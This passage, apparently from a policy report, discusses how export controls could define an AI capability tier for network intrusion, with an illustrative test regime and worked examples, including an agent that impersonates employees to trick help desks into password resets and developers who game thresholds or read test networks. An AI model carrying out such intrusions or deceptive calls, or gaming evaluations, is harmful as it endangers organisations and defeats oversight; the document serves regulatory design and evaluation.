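**Exclusion notes** exempt harmless items that a threshold would otherwise catch. The US chip entry, for example, excludes weaker chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Because a designer can try to make a dangerous product fit the exclusion, an exclusion should depend on something the seller can't change just by changing its marketing. China's public-domain exclusion is a good example, because anyone can check whether a model is available for download.

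**"Specially designed"** narrows an entry according to how an item was developed. US regulations cover an item if its development gave it the properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the listed performance or function. They then exclude some items, such as ordinary screws, and parts that a maker developed for both listed and unlisted products. These exclusions keep an entry for missiles from covering every bolt in a missile. However, officials have to examine design records to apply the term, and it suits general-purpose AI badly. Developers build their strongest models for nearly every purpose, so a tier for agents "specially designed" for hacking could miss the agents most capable of hacking and include a weak model that a student retrained for a class project.

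**Official classification on request** settles borderline cases before a company risks a penalty. US exporters can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify an item. During China's interim registration, exporters must judge for themselves whether a technology is covered, though they can consult the ministries, according to Wallstreetcn's (华尔街见闻) *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). A regulator would need about 13 experts to answer questions about agents from 300 companies a year if each answer took one expert two weeks. Some companies may also avoid asking because they expect an unwelcome answer.

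**A middle band** replaces a sharp line with a range in which officials decide case by case. It makes a product just below the main threshold less attractive, because officials can still refuse it. Its drawbacks are that it relies on officials' discretion and often on claims that are hard to check. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, an applicant seeking US approval to sell an advanced chip to China must certify that the sale won't materially delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. The applicant must also identify downstream users and prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory can test the chip, but the Institute considers it structurally very difficult to verify inside China what a buyer intends to do with it.

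Scheduled review is the main defence against decay, but officials may review a rule late or consider changing it in only one direction. China's ministry promises to adjust its catalogue as technology develops, but the only change it mentions is removing technologies that are outdated or no longer advanced. It does not mention lowering a threshold when a capability becomes easier to reach.

### An illustrative definition

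The following illustrative definition combines these devices for one upper tier. No government has adopted or proposed it. It is meant to keep hostile users from gaining the ability to break into well-defended networks. Developers of models in this tier would have to protect the weights from theft and check the identity of customers who want to use the model without its cyber safeguards. Operators who run such a model themselves would have to keep logs and control who can use it.

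**Tier 3: network intrusion**

1. **Scope.** A model is in Tier 3 if it takes full control of a test network in at least one of the 12 runs of the standard test. It is also in Tier 3 if two independent testers have each got it to take control of a comparable network, with the owner's permission, for no more than $20,000.
2. **Standard test.** An independent tester runs the model four times on each of three networks that its developer has not seen. Each network has at least 30 machines, current security updates, automated defences and no planted weakness. The model starts with one ordinary employee's account. A run lasts up to 72 hours and costs up to $1,000, at the lowest price at which anyone sells access to the model. The cyber safeguards are off. The tester chooses the tools and surrounding software, and repeats any run that succeeds only through a fault in the test.
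3. **Aggregation.** The tester may run any number of copies together, as long as they share the $1,000. Agents that pursue the same goal and exchange information count as one team, whoever owns or hosts them. The regulator can order a test of any team as if it were a single model, including a team that combines different models.
4. **Middle band.** If no run succeeds but the model gets through at least half of the steps of the attack on average, the tester carries out 24 more runs. One success puts the model in Tier 3. If there is none, the regulator decides case by case.
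5. **Exclusion.** An operator has no Tier 3 duties if it reaches the model only through a hosted service that keeps the cyber safeguards on. The developer's duties still apply.
6. **Untested models.** A model is provisionally in Tier 3 if it took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or if its developer trained it from the weights or answers of a Tier 3 model. A completed test replaces the provisional tier. The regulator can order a test of any other model.
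7. **Review.** The regulator reviews this definition on 1 April 2027 and every three months after that. It also does so within 30 days after an open-weight model enters the tier. If it misses a review, the definition stays in force.

The time limit comes from Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours. A 24-hour limit would have stopped at least half of its runs, and a shorter one might have kept it out of the tier.

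The definition sets the budget in dollars because $1,000 buys a longer attempt as computing becomes cheaper, both for the tester and for an attacker. A limit of 100 million tokens would stay the same while attackers could afford more. The definition uses the lowest price on the market because a developer could otherwise halve the length of the test by doubling its list price.

Training compute appears only in clause 6, where it determines which models are in the tier until someone tests them. A developer that trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP avoids the provisional tier, but the regulator can still order a test.

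If a review is missed, the definition stays in force. Companies have much of the information that a review needs, and they would have a reason to delay providing it if a missed review caused the tier to lapse. Under clause 7, a company that wants lighter duties has a reason to provide its evidence on time. However, an outdated definition can remain in force for years if nobody with influence objects to it.

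The test is cheap to run. The first 12 runs cost at most $12,000, and the extra 24 cost at most another $24,000. But building the networks is slow. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, so three networks of similar quality might take one team 15 months. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer may be able to read everything the model sees during the test. To be safe, the regulator would have to use each network only once per developer.

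### Three borderline agents

**A repair agent.** A company sells a hosted agent that finds flaws in its customers' software and fixes them. In the standard test, suppose that it has a 5% chance of taking over a network in any one run. The chance of at least one success in 12 runs is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The result of the first 12 runs is therefore close to a coin toss, and two regulators that tested the agent separately would disagree about half the time. But an attacker who stole the weights and made 50 attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once if no defender interfered, so the agent probably belongs in the tier.

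The middle band helps if the agent usually gets at least halfway through the attack. With all 36 runs, the chance of at least one success rises to 84%. Two regulators using the test alone would still disagree about a quarter of the time, and clause 4 leaves the remaining cases to their judgement.

If the agent enters the tier, its developer has to guard the weights. Customers who use the service with its safeguards on have no new duties. Some customers will want the safeguards off because they need the agent to prove that a flaw is real. The developer has to check who these customers are. For a small software firm, the check takes some time but doesn't stop it from repairing its software.

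A security consultancy runs 250 copies of a small open-weight model. Each copy tries a different way into a network, costs $4 to run, and has a 0.2% chance of success. A test that runs one copy at a time, for 12 attempts, would almost certainly miss this model, since the chance of at least one success is only 2.4%.

Under clause 3, the tester can spend $1,000 on all 250 copies in each run. If their attempts are independent, at least one copy succeeds in

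1 − 0.998²⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of runs, and a success somewhere in 12 runs is nearly certain. Copies of one model often share weaknesses, however. If none of them can break into 40% of networks, a test that used the same network for all 12 runs would catch the model only about 60% of the time. With four runs on each of three networks, the figure is about 89%, which is the reason for the extra building work.

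The model then enters the tier, but its weights are already public, so the tier can't keep it from hostile users. The hosted-service exclusion doesn't apply to an online shop that runs its own copy to answer customers, so the shop has to meet the operator's duties even though its copy does nothing dangerous.

Clause 7 gives the regulator 30 days to respond. The regulator could drop the duties for this model and raise the threshold to a harder network, perhaps one monitored by a security team. It could also keep some duties for operators to prevent accidents, but those duties would form a different tier.

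The third agent is poor at hacking but very persuasive on the telephone. It calls a company's help desk, pretends to be an employee who has lost a phone, and talks the staff into resetting a password. It gets into one in five real companies this way.

In the standard test, this agent has no one to call. If it fails all 12 runs and completes only a few steps on average, it doesn't reach the middle band either, so it appears harmless on this test.

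The second part of clause 1 could still catch it. Two testers could each get permission to try the agent on a real company with a real help desk. If five companies agree to take part, the chance that the agent gets into at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Someone has to suspect the agent first, though, because the ordinary test shows no sign of danger. The company also has to let strangers deceive its staff.

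The regulator could add simulated employees, played by other AI models, to the standard test, but they would probably behave differently from tired people at a real help desk. If they were too trusting, ordinary customer service agents might start to pass, and if they were too suspicious, the caller would still fail. The regulator would need trials with people to set the right level of trust, and would have to repeat them as companies trained their staff to expect such calls.

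Clause 1 requires full control of a network, which leaves out some serious attacks. An agent that breaks into one mailbox and copies ten years of medical correspondence would not meet the clause, because it controls only that mailbox. The regulator could count the theft of marked files as a success, but would then have to decide which files matter and how many an agent must take.

An attacker who spends $1 million may also get results that no tester reproduces for $20,000. Raising the testing budget limit would bring more models into the tier, including some that only a few governments could afford to use this way, and those governments may be able to train their own models.
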